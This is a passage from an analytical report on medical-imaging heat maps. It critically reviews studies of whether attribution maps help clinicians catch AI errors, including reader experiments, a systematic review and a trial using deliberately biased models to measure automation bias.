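For all four algorithms, predictions were more likely to be correct when coverage was higher. Each additional percentage point of coverage multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by between 1.013 and 1.039, depending on the algorithm. Ten additional points would raise the chance of a correct prediction from 79.3% to about 81% for the algorithm with the weakest association, and from 77.2% to about 83% for the one with the strongest.

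Thijssen and colleagues also measured how much of the polyp lay outside the hot area, and the results for the two algorithms conflicted. Having more of the polyp outside the hot area was associated with correct predictions for the first algorithm and wrong ones for the second, although the second result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that the first algorithm focused on the most relevant part of the polyp. That is possible, but they didn't test it by altering the images.

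The task may explain part of the difference from the chest radiographs. The endoscopist already knows where the polyp is and only wants to know what kind it is, so heat on the surrounding bowel is suspicious whichever kind the program predicts. On a chest radiograph, the program has to decide whether there is any disease, and the evidence could be almost anywhere in the chest. Coverage is also a stricter measure than enrichment, because a polyp is a much smaller and more specific target than the whole chest.

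But coverage doesn't account for how much of the image the polyp fills. An even, uninformative map would have 20% coverage if the polyp filled 20% of the image and 60% if it filled 60%. A close view could therefore raise coverage and make the polyp easier to classify, even if the map had no connection to the algorithm's reasoning. Thijssen and colleagues adjusted for the polyp's size in millimetres, which doesn't measure how much of the image it fills.

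They also didn't compare coverage with the algorithms' confidence. A clear image could produce both a confident prediction and a well-placed map, in which case coverage might add no information to the confidence score. Saporta and colleagues found some evidence of a link between confidence and map placement on chest radiographs. *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT* reports a similar pattern with a detection model instead of a heat map. The detector found 69% of lesions overall, 71% in the cases the classifier got right, and 74% in those it got right with high confidence.

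Another problem is that only 28 of the 376 polyps were benign. Calling every polyp premalignant would have been right for 93% of them, while the algorithms were right on 65% to 79% of the images. Because so few polyps were benign, a correct prediction was nearly always "premalignant". The association between heat on the polyp and correct predictions could therefore mean only that heat tends to fall on the polyp when the algorithm predicts "premalignant", whether or not it is right. Analyzing the benign polyps alone could help to settle this, but 28 would be too few for a firm result.

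Thijssen and colleagues suggest that an endoscopist who sees a poorly placed map could reposition the endoscope and take another image. This takes little effort, and a second image could help even if the map doesn't indicate whether the first prediction was wrong. To show that the map is useful, a trial would have to compare repositioning after a poorly placed map with repositioning after a low confidence score.

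### Other ways to use the map

In a preprint, Chapagai and colleagues rule out a useful gain in detecting wrong predictions from one summary of each heat map, its concentration on the chest. Other summaries could do better, and the team mentions disagreement between attribution methods as a candidate because it was large in their data. They didn't test attribution methods designed for transformers.

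The size of an explanation might also help reveal wrong predictions. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) uses a different kind of explanation, a small set of pixels that, if unchanged, provably keeps the network's answer the same as long as the other pixels change only within set limits. On handwritten digits and traffic signs, the size of this set separated correct predictions from wrong ones about as well as the network's confidence did. These images are much simpler than radiographs, and it is unknown whether the result would hold at a new hospital.

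The preprint also didn't test human readers. A radiologist can see that a red patch lies over a normal vessel or an old scar, which enrichment doesn't measure, and might therefore reject the flag. It is unclear whether people do this well. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (2021), people looking at ordinary photographs recognized wrong predictions 59.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 60.8% with only the confidence score. But radiologists know far more about radiographs than the average person knows about a classifier's photographs, so only experiments with clinicians can show whether they can use the map to detect errors better than the software can.

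## Clinicians' accuracy with and without heat maps

As the pneumothorax study with the Lunit software illustrates, comparing clinicians with and without AI measures the effect of the whole display, not of the heat map alone. When a study also tests clinicians who see the program's answer without the map, the total gain splits into two parts:

(AI with map − alone) = (AI without map − alone) + (AI with map − AI without map)

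*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) measured separately how an AI's answer and its heat map affected the accuracy of Canadian neurosurgeons. Average accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points after the neurosurgeons saw the AI's answer and by another 0.8 points after they saw the map. Without the answer-only condition, the study would have shown only the combined gain of 6.0 points, which readers could easily have credited to the map.

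A heat map can raise clinicians' accuracy without helping them judge whether the program is right. Suppose a map gives no information about whether the program is right but makes its answer more persuasive, so that clinicians choosing between two diagnoses adopt that answer 5 percentage points more often. Their accuracy rises by 5 points on the cases the program gets right and falls by 5 on the cases it gets wrong. If the program is right 88% of the time, their overall accuracy rises by 3.8 points, which would look like a benefit of heat maps. If it is right only 40% of the time, their overall accuracy falls by 1 point. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, because the overall figure depends on how many wrong ones they included.

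The order of the conditions matters too. Jin's team asked each neurosurgeon about the same scan three times, with more information each time. This controls for differences between readers and between cases, but the map always comes last, after the reader has committed to an answer. Randomly assigning readers to see the map or not avoids this problem but takes many more readers, because their skill varies. In a crossover study, each reader works under both conditions, and the order varies between readers.

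### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

The 35 participants in the Canadian study were 12 attending neurosurgeons, 2 fellows and 21 residents. They had to decide from an MRI scan whether a glioma, a type of brain tumour, was a glioblastoma (the most aggressive grade) or of a lower grade. Laboratory examination of the tumours had established the correct answers. Jin and colleagues had chosen the 25 scans to preserve the program's usual mix of right and wrong answers, and it was right on 22 of them.

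The neurosurgeon graded each scan, could revise the grade after seeing the model's, and could revise it again after seeing a heat map. The team had compared 16 attribution methods by computer and picked SmoothGrad because its maps followed the model's decisions most closely. The result is therefore less likely to be due to a careless choice of method, although the best of the 16 could still be poor.

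The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the program's grade, and 88.5% with both the grade and the heat map. Only the first increase was statistically significant (p = 0.002, compared with p = 0.35 for the second). The second increase, 0.8 points, amounts to about one more correctly graded scan for every five neurosurgeons.

The counts of individual decisions show where the gains came from. Their percentages are slightly lower than the averages because six neurosurgeons stopped early and so contributed fewer decisions.

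| Program's answer | Correct alone | Correct with the program's grade | Correct with grade and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| Wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |
| All 759 decisions | 626 (82%) | 654 (86%) | 659 (87%) |

When clinicians saw the program's grade, they changed 44 of their answers, each time to match the program's. The program was usually right, so 36 of the changes corrected errors and 8 introduced new ones.

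The heat map raised the number of correct decisions from 654 to 659 out of 759. Always choosing correctly between the neurosurgeon's original answer and the program's would have given 720 correct decisions (95%), and an explanation is supposed to help with that choice. In 47 decisions, the neurosurgeon and the program had agreed on a wrong grade before the map appeared, and the neurosurgeon corrected only 3 of these after seeing it.

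The neurosurgeons changed 13 answers after seeing the map, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. The systematic review by Ud Din and colleagues, introduced at the start of this report, says that 31% of the changes were wrong, which is correct but based on only four decisions. Thirteen coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time, so the changes are consistent with the map having no overall effect on accuracy.

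The results are also consistent with a small benefit. A pilot study had suggested that 13 participants would be enough, but that number was calculated to detect the much larger effect of showing the program's grade. Showing the map last may have hidden some of its value, because people who have answered the same question twice may not want to change their minds. However, a third look at a scan can lead to a correction even without a map. The team also excluded anyone whose accuracy without help was 55% or less, to remove people who were guessing. This could have excluded some weak readers who had more to gain from help.

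Jin and colleagues think the maps failed because they lacked explicit reasons and descriptions of clinical features that could expose a wrong prediction. That fits the results, since a red area over a tumour doesn't show its grade. The researchers also cite a study of heat maps for diabetic retinopathy with a similar outcome, and two experiments in which laypeople estimated ages or made criminal justice decisions. In each case, the AI's prediction improved accuracy, but adding the explanation didn't improve it further.

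### Geneticists in two random groups

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of the map coming last by randomly assigning 31 medical geneticists to see a program's probabilities either alone (18 people) or with heat maps (13). The geneticists looked at photographs of children's faces and decided whether each child had one of five genetic syndromes, and which one, or was unaffected. Photographs of faces are quite different from radiographs, but diagnosis from either depends on visual signs that a heat map could point out.

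Each geneticist diagnosed 18 photographs without help, then saw each one again with the program's output and could change the diagnosis. The attribution method DeepLIFT produced the maps. The geneticists in the map group also saw scores for how relevant the eyes, nose and mouth were, so the experiment measures the effect of the maps and scores together.

Sümer and colleagues chose the photographs so that the program was right on two out of every three, which made it wrong more often than in the Canadian study. The table gives the change in the geneticists' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the program's output.

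| Photographs | Probabilities only | Probabilities with maps |
|---|---|---|
| All | +5.6 | +3.1 |
| Program right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Program wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| More obvious facial signs | +13.6 | +14.4 |
| Subtler facial signs | −2.3 | −8.3 |

Overall, the group without maps improved by 2.5 points more than the group with maps, a difference of less than half a photograph per person. The groups were too small to give a precise estimate of the true difference. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from 11.5 points worse with maps to 6.5 points better. The difference on photographs that the program classified correctly was not statistically significant either.

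Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by about 21 points in both groups, although the map group could see what the program had supposedly relied on. The maps may have affected confidence more than accuracy. On a scale from −2 to 2, confidence rose by 0.41 with maps and 0.30 without them when the program was right, and fell by 0.15 with maps and 0.06 without them when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction, and Sümer and colleagues conclude that the explanations prompted users to evaluate images with false predictions critically, but if so, the extra doubt didn't lead to more correct diagnoses.

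Accuracy fell in both groups for people with subtle signs, the cases where a geneticist would most want help. It fell by 8.3 points with heat maps and 2.3 points without them, but the preprint reports no test of this difference.

### Lower accuracy with the tumour marked

A program trained to find the lesion can also provide a location. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested this with 28 clinicians, including 17 radiologists and 5 oncologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with four versions of a program that showed progressively more information. One network made the diagnosis and a separate segmentation network outlined the suspected tumour, so the outline did not explain the diagnosis.

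Clinicians were significantly more accurate with each of the four versions than when they worked alone, but accuracy was higher with the simplest version than with the two that showed the tumour's location. The figures below come from the statistical model that Rezaeian and colleagues fitted to the results.

| What the program showed | Clinicians' accuracy | p-value, compared with diagnosis only |
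|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1% | 0.835 |
| The same, with the tumour's location | 66.3% | 0.005 |
| The same, with areas of low and high confidence | 66.8% | 0.009 |

Reviewers often cite this result as evidence that explanations can harm performance. The drop of 7.3 points is statistically significant, but the study's design means it could have other causes. Each clinician saw the four versions in the same order, with ten images per version. If each version had its own ten images, one difficult image could account for most of the drop, because 7.3 points is about 20 wrong answers across the 28 clinicians, and a single image misread by all of them would produce 28. If the same images were reused, practice should have improved accuracy on the later versions, but fatigue could have reduced it.

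Clinicians agreed with the program about as often when it showed the tumour's location as when it gave only a diagnosis, but they were less accurate when shown the location. The program may have been wrong more often on the images in the location condition, or the outlines may have made its wrong suggestions more convincing and its right ones less so. Accuracy broken down by whether the program was right would help distinguish these explanations, but the preprint reports only overall accuracy and accuracy by type of diagnosis.

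Clinicians spent about 55% longer on each image with the most detailed version than with the diagnosis only, although the effect of the extra detail on their accuracy was uncertain. A single outline made almost no difference to their speed. The program alone was 81% accurate on the ultrasound collection, higher than the clinicians achieved with any version of it, but that figure may not apply to the images they saw.

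### Finer maps and different colours

Each of these experiments tested one map design, and another might have worked better. Ud Din and colleagues describe two experiments on map design, run by overlapping research teams with 16 clinicians in each experiment. In a 2023 crossover study, Natali and colleagues added colour-coded saliency maps to an AI's predictions and found no improvement in orthopaedists' diagnostic accuracy. This comparison measures the maps' own contribution, and its result agrees with those from the neurosurgeons and geneticists.

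In 2024, Famiglini and colleagues compared class activation maps and found that those based on the network's lower-level features, in traditional colours, led to higher accuracy than those based on higher-level ones. One possible reason is that lower-level features usually come from earlier layers, whose finer grids could mark the abnormality more precisely. But this comparison doesn't show whether either kind of map was better than having no map, since the worse one could have reduced accuracy while the better one had no effect.

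Some small studies have reported more encouraging results. Jungmann and colleagues (2023) tested four radiologists on breast findings in BI-RADS category 4 (suspicious abnormalities). Their paper's title says that transparency and interpretability measures improved performance. A 2025 study of brain haemorrhages on CT, with nine clinicians, also reported better accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues rate both studies as having a high risk of bias. They classify both as before-and-after comparisons, in which improvement can come from the prediction, the explanation or a second look at the case. In a prostate MRI study with ten radiologists, attribution maps didn't improve lesion detection.

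These experiments don't rule out that a well-designed map could help with a particular task. A map that marks an easily missed nodule is more likely to improve accuracy than one that highlights a large tumour everyone can see. In the Canadian study, the neurosurgeons already knew that each patient had a glioma and only had to grade it. A study of a program that searches for small lesions would test a different use of the map, provided that readers in the comparison group also learn which findings the program flagged.

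### A heat map in the emergency department

Reader studies take place away from patients, so evidence from a working hospital would be especially valuable. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues describe a hospital deployment in which emergency physicians had access to heat maps on chest radiographs during the COVID-19 pandemic. They write that the physicians didn't change their diagnostic decisions, but this differs from the account in the original report.

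*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes a program used in two emergency departments in Southern California. The program produced overlays for more than 1,800 radiographs, each about four minutes after the radiograph was taken, and physicians could open them in their usual viewing software. During one month in the spring of 2020, research assistants remotely questioned physicians about 202 of the radiographs, and 24 attending physicians and 21 residents answered.

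For 41 of the 202 radiographs, or 20%, the physician said that the overlay had contributed to medical decisions. The survey then asked which decisions, and physicians could choose more than one:

| Decision | Number of the 41 radiographs |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Diagnostic testing | 11 |
| Time spent in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

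The overlay thus contributed to the final diagnosis for 3% of the radiographs in the survey, according to the physicians. Some physicians also said it had led them to order a COVID-19 test that came back positive, or had shown them a faint abnormality they had missed. The review's claim is roughly right for most of the radiographs, but it is wrong if it means that the physicians made no changes.

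The survey doesn't show whether the changes were improvements, because Carlile and colleagues didn't measure diagnostic accuracy and had no comparison group. The physicians could decline to answer, so those who liked the tool may have been more willing to take part. Physicians can also misjudge what influenced them. One might have ordered the same test after reading the radiograph alone, or followed the overlay without realising it.

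The deployment also can't show what a heat map adds to a prediction, because physicians were given no prediction separate from the map. The program used segmentation to estimate the probability of pneumonia at each pixel and displayed these probabilities as colours. The review incorrectly calls the results Grad-CAM maps. The team could have shown physicians a number but chose the map so that physicians would interpret the output themselves, with the patient's condition in mind.

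### What the systematic review counts

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies, of which they rated only 8 as having a low risk of bias. The studies had a median of 10 clinicians, and 33 of them had 10 or fewer.

It counts how many studies found a positive, mixed, null or negative effect on each outcome, using only studies that it considers to have measured the outcome explicitly:

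| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions and accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

According to the third row, explanations improved clinicians' decisions in about two-thirds of the studies. But the review allows the baseline to be either AI without an explanation or no AI at all. A study that compares against no AI can count as evidence for explanations even if only the prediction helped. The Canadian study had both baselines, and the review counts it as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, although it correctly reports elsewhere that the map added no significant improvement.

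The row also combines different explanations. One of its positive examples is a rise in accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% when clinicians saw similar cases, which isn't evidence about heat maps. A vote counts the same whether a study had 4 readers or 35, and whether accuracy rose by 1 point or 10. Ud Din and colleagues considered the studies too different for a meta-analysis, which would have estimated an average effect and given more weight to precise results. That is a good reason not to pool them, but counting votes still combines studies that are too different.

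Some of the votes may not concern diagnostic decisions. In a separate classification, the review places 21 of the 51 studies in two groups that collected clinicians' opinions or visual checks without measuring diagnostic behaviour. That leaves 30 studies, but the table lists 34 as measuring decisions or accuracy, so at least four must have been classified inconsistently.

The bias ratings are based on how well a study suits its own design and how many people took part, so a survey can receive a good rating without providing any evidence about accuracy. The emergency department survey is one of the eight studies rated low-risk. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues describe another of the eight, with 118 participants, as the most rigorous of all, but those participants were not medical experts. They acknowledge this limitation but still include the 118 in their total of 861 clinicians, even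 though their criteria required studies to involve healthcare professionals.

The review also reports that there are no randomized controlled trials. But one of its own low-risk studies, the experiment with geneticists, had a control group and randomly assigned participants to see explanations or not, although it was small, online and did not involve patients. The reference list omits a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA*, which the next section covers. The search may explain such omissions, because it required terms related to surveys or questionnaires, which an experiment on diagnostic accuracy might not use.

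The review's written conclusions are more cautious than its table. Ud Din and colleagues find that attribution maps often improve clinicians' opinions of AI but rarely lead to measurable improvements in diagnosis, especially in well-controlled studies. The individual experiments support this conclusion better than the votes do. Of the eight low-risk studies, only two, one with neurosurgeons and one with geneticists, tested whether adding an attribution map to a prediction changed accuracy. Together they had 66 participants, and neither used X-rays, the most common type of image in the review.

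## Clinicians' reliance on wrong advice when a heat map is shown

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician acts on an incorrect flag, for example by giving antibiotics to a patient who doesn't have pneumonia. In an error of omission, the clinician overlooks something because the program didn't flag it. Heat maps are supposed to prevent errors of commission by showing when a flag has a faulty basis.

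Specialists also follow wrong advice. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement by a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI advice led radiologists to wrong decisions on mammograms, lung nodules and chest radiographs. A heat map could make such errors rarer or make the wrong advice more convincing.

### Equal averages, opposite effects

Suppose three groups of clinicians each diagnose 100 patients with help from a program that is right about 80 of them. The first group sees only the program's answer. The second also sees a heat map that makes the answer more persuasive, and the third also sees a heat map that makes clinicians more sceptical. The table shows how many patients each group diagnoses correctly.

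| What clinicians see | Program right (80 patients) | Program wrong (20 patients) | All 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Answer and persuasive map | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Answer and map that prompts scepticism | 68 | 14 | 82 |

When the program is wrong, clinicians misdiagnose 14 of the 20 patients with the persuasive map and 6 with the other one. If a study reported only the last column, readers would wrongly conclude that neither map had any effect.

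The map's overall effect also depends on the program's accuracy, as in the previous section. If the program were right about only 60% of patients at another hospital, and clinicians responded to the persuasive map as before, the map would lower their accuracy from 74% to 69%.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, on chest radiographs with AI advice and two kinds of explanation. Local explanations marked the area of the radiograph behind the advice, while global ones showed what the disease typically looks like. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

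The 2.5-point difference on wrong advice is too small to show that marking an area makes such advice more persuasive. But physicians gave a wrong answer in about three-quarters of the cases with wrong advice, whichever explanation they saw. Because the study only compared two explanations, it can't show how physicians would have done with the advice alone.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

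Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. The trial (NCT06098950) ran online from April 2022 to January 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could not get enough oxygen into the blood. Each description gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest radiograph. The clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure, or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient could have several of these conditions or none.

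Each clinician saw two vignettes without AI as a baseline, then six with AI. A ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, who always gave the right diagnosis, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. The AI scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the scores and 226 to also see explanations. BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registry record, describes the explanations as Grad-CAM maps that appeared only for scores above 50.

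In three of the six AI vignettes, all the scores came from a standard model. In the other three, the model was biased for one diagnosis, which differed between clinicians:

- The model biased for heart failure gave a high score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The model biased for pneumonia gave a high score to every patient aged 80 or over.
- The model biased for COPD gave a high score to every patient whose radiograph the team had altered with an image filter.

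The scores for the other two diagnoses still came from the standard model. The table combines the changes and 95% intervals from Jabbour and colleagues with the accuracy levels from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
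| Standard model, scores and maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, scores and maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without heat maps, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. That fits the study's design, because all three biases gave certain patients high scores.

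With the biased model, clinicians' accuracy was 2.3 points higher with maps than without them, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps therefore recovered about a fifth of the loss, though this could be due to chance. The interval includes both a small additional harm and a recovery of nearly two-thirds of the loss, so the trial doesn't prove that the maps had no effect. But the maps are unlikely to have made up the whole loss, since even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points below their baseline.

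The standard model's scores significantly improved on the baseline both with and without maps. The two gains differ by only 1.5 points and their intervals overlap widely, so these results don't show that the maps added anything.

The trial also provides little evidence that maps make wrong advice more persuasive. The estimated effect of the maps was slightly positive under both models, though they did little to prevent the harm caused by the biased scores.

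### What the biased maps showed

To make the biased pneumonia maps, the team trained a network to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one that highlights the patient's bones, whose density changes with age. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. Co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023) that the map for the model biased by weight highlighted body fat.

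To guard against the age and weight biases, clinicians only needed to notice that the heat map's colour was in the wrong place for the disease and treat the score with suspicion. They could do this without identifying the bias itself, which the heat map doesn't name. A patch of colour over a collarbone, for example, doesn't identify age as the reason for the score. Heat maps were arguably less suited to revealing the image filter bias, because a filter changes the whole radiograph and so has no particular location to highlight.

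Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious, with the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. The researchers expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions. The faults in the age and weight models were therefore close to the easiest kind to spot from a heat map. Chapagai and colleagues found that the maps for ordinary false positives usually highlight something inside the chest, which makes those errors harder to spot.

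The trial's participants may have been less able to use the maps than other clinicians. They were relatively young, with a median age of 34, and they treated hospital patients rather than specialising in imaging. A radiologist might more readily recognise that a highlighted collarbone has nothing to do with pneumonia. Two-thirds of the participants, AuntMinnie reports, didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so some might have done better with training.

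An online survey also differs from a hospital ward, where clinicians can examine the patient again or ask a colleague but have less time. In an editorial published with the trial, Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure would probably make errors from automation bias worse. The two baseline vignettes always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the changes from baseline. The comparison between clinicians with and without maps doesn't have this problem, because both groups went through the conditions in the same order.

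### Radiologists and invented advice on mammograms

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to grade both breasts on 15 mammograms, which gave 2,760 decisions. The radiologists used the BI-RADS scale, on which higher categories mean greater suspicion of cancer. The researchers told them that the suggestions they would see came from a real AI, but had made the suggestions up. Of the 30 suggestions, 22 were right, 4 were too high and 4 were too low. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by one category, and the other two were off by two.

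A senior radiologist had drawn heat maps by hand, marking the area most likely to be pathological. In the first of two experiments, one group could see only the AI's suggestions, a second could also open the maps, and a third could open both the maps and a bar chart that rated features such as the shape and edge of a mass.

Across both experiments, radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The three groups in the first experiment didn't differ significantly in their errors.

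Some of the 50-point gap could be due to the cases. The wrong suggestions were always for the same eight breasts, which may have been harder to grade, and no group read the mammograms without AI. But the radiologists' errors usually went in the same direction as the AI's and were largest where the AI was off by two categories. Harder cases alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

The result for the maps is less certain than the total of 2,760 decisions suggests, because many of those decisions came from a second experiment in which every group had the explanations. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues call the work a pilot study. They give no interval for the effect of the maps, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

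The maps couldn't be faithful, since no model produced them. The experiment tested whether a plausible mark on the breast helps a radiologist reject a wrong grade. There is little reason to expect this, because a hot area doesn't show the grade, just as it didn't for the brain tumours in Jin and colleagues' study.

The radiologists opened the maps in 83% of the cases where they were available. Most commonly, in 52% of cases, they opened the map first and the AI's suggestion second. This suggests that many used the map to decide where to look, not to check advice they had already read. They paid much less attention to the bar charts, which they viewed for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

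### Radiographers who saw the map before the answer

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed participants the heat map before the AI's answer, whereas most experiments show it with the answer or afterwards. In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities on radiographs of the arm and hand. They judged each image first without a heat map and then with one. After viewing all the images from an examination, they learned whether the AI had classified it as normal and with what confidence.

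The AI had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment. The table gives the average accuracy of all participants.

| Examinations | Before any AI output | After the heat map | After the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
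| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

The map alone made no difference to accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 3.5 points after participants saw the map but before they saw the wrong answer. A map might therefore mislead people even without a diagnosis beside it, but Rainey and colleagues found that this fall was not statistically significant.

There was a significant drop after the map was shown for examinations with an abnormality (p = 0.015). The paper's text reports a drop from 65.9% to 57.6%, which is larger than the one in its table. Some participants had evidently seen an abnormality and then changed their minds when they saw the map.

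The rise in accuracy after the AI's answer is harder to interpret. Participants first judged single images, but the reference diagnosis applied to the whole examination. Someone who correctly saw no fracture on one view of a broken wrist may have been marked wrong. By the time the AI's answer appeared, participants had seen every view, which could have improved their accuracy even without the AI. Comparing accuracy before and after the map is fairer because participants had seen the same images both times.

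Rainey and colleagues also measured how often people changed their initial diagnosis (decision switching). Students said they switched 23.5% of the time after seeing the heat map and 32.7% after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, its combined output lowered accuracy by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among radiographers. This suggests that less experienced people are more easily misled, but the mammography study found no significant difference in errors by experience.

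Participants' trust in the AI, which they rated from 0 to 5, fell during the experiment from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. They seem to have noticed that the AI was unreliable, but a person can distrust an AI in general without knowing which of its answers to reject.

Participants' low accuracy limits how far these results apply to hospitals. Before seeing any AI output, they were right only about half the time, as expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. They used their own devices, and 43% took part on a mobile phone, where a fine fracture could be hard to see with or without a map.

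### Where physicians look when the advice is unsafe

Final diagnoses don't show whether clinicians used an explanation to check the advice, but eye tracking can at least show whether they looked at it. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues fitted 19 intensive care physicians with eye-tracking glasses in a simulated hospital room. The task didn't involve medical images or heat maps. The physicians examined a mannequin and its charts, then chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation from a fictional AI and could change the doses.

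Four explanations appeared beside each recommendation, including similar cases from the training data and the importance of each patient measurement. Physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but this difference was not clear.

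The physicians seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the dose, but they didn't clearly turn to the explanations to find out why. They could recognize an unsafe dose from their own knowledge, but a faint shadow that has been wrongly flagged may not look like a mistake. Nagendran and colleagues caution that 19 physicians were too few to detect a modest increase in attention to the explanations.

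*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a similar simulation with similar results. Physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop all of the unsafe ones, and they paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. A minority of physicians also followed unsafe advice because human colleagues pressured them.

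Radiologists might behave differently when they can check an explanation directly against the image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* uses eye tracking to test whether readers of chest radiographs return to the original image. According to its title, they do when the explanation is verifiable. Rechecking the image would be better than reading only the AI's answer, but a reader who looks again at a misleading shadow can still make the wrong diagnosis.

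### Why a map may fail as a check

Clinicians may treat the heat map as confirmation of the classifier's score, even though both come from the same network. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues write that busy people may use an explanation selectively to justify a decision they already favour, and that the mere presence of a sophisticated explanation can make the AI seem sound.

In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT before and after seeing an AI's output. Their confidence in the nodules they had found changed in 82 assessments and rose in 75 of them. The type of output made no significant difference to their assessments. A clinician who has become more confident has less reason to examine a heat map critically.

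A map can also draw attention away from other parts of the image. If it highlights a harmless scar, the radiologist may spend less time on the diseased part of the lung. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that this kind of shortcut might explain why radiologists in their study graded breasts too high (20% of decisions) more often than too low (16%). That is speculative, since the errors made by the groups with maps didn't differ significantly from those made by the group without maps.

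Studies of older computer-aided detection programs, which mark suspicious spots on an image, provide better evidence about attention. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research in which radiologists using such a program were more likely to miss abnormal findings on mammograms when the program had also missed them. In other studies, a poor program did the most harm when radiologists saw its marks from the start rather than after their own reading. Showing a heat map only after the clinician has reached a diagnosis might therefore reduce the harm, but these studies didn't test heat maps.

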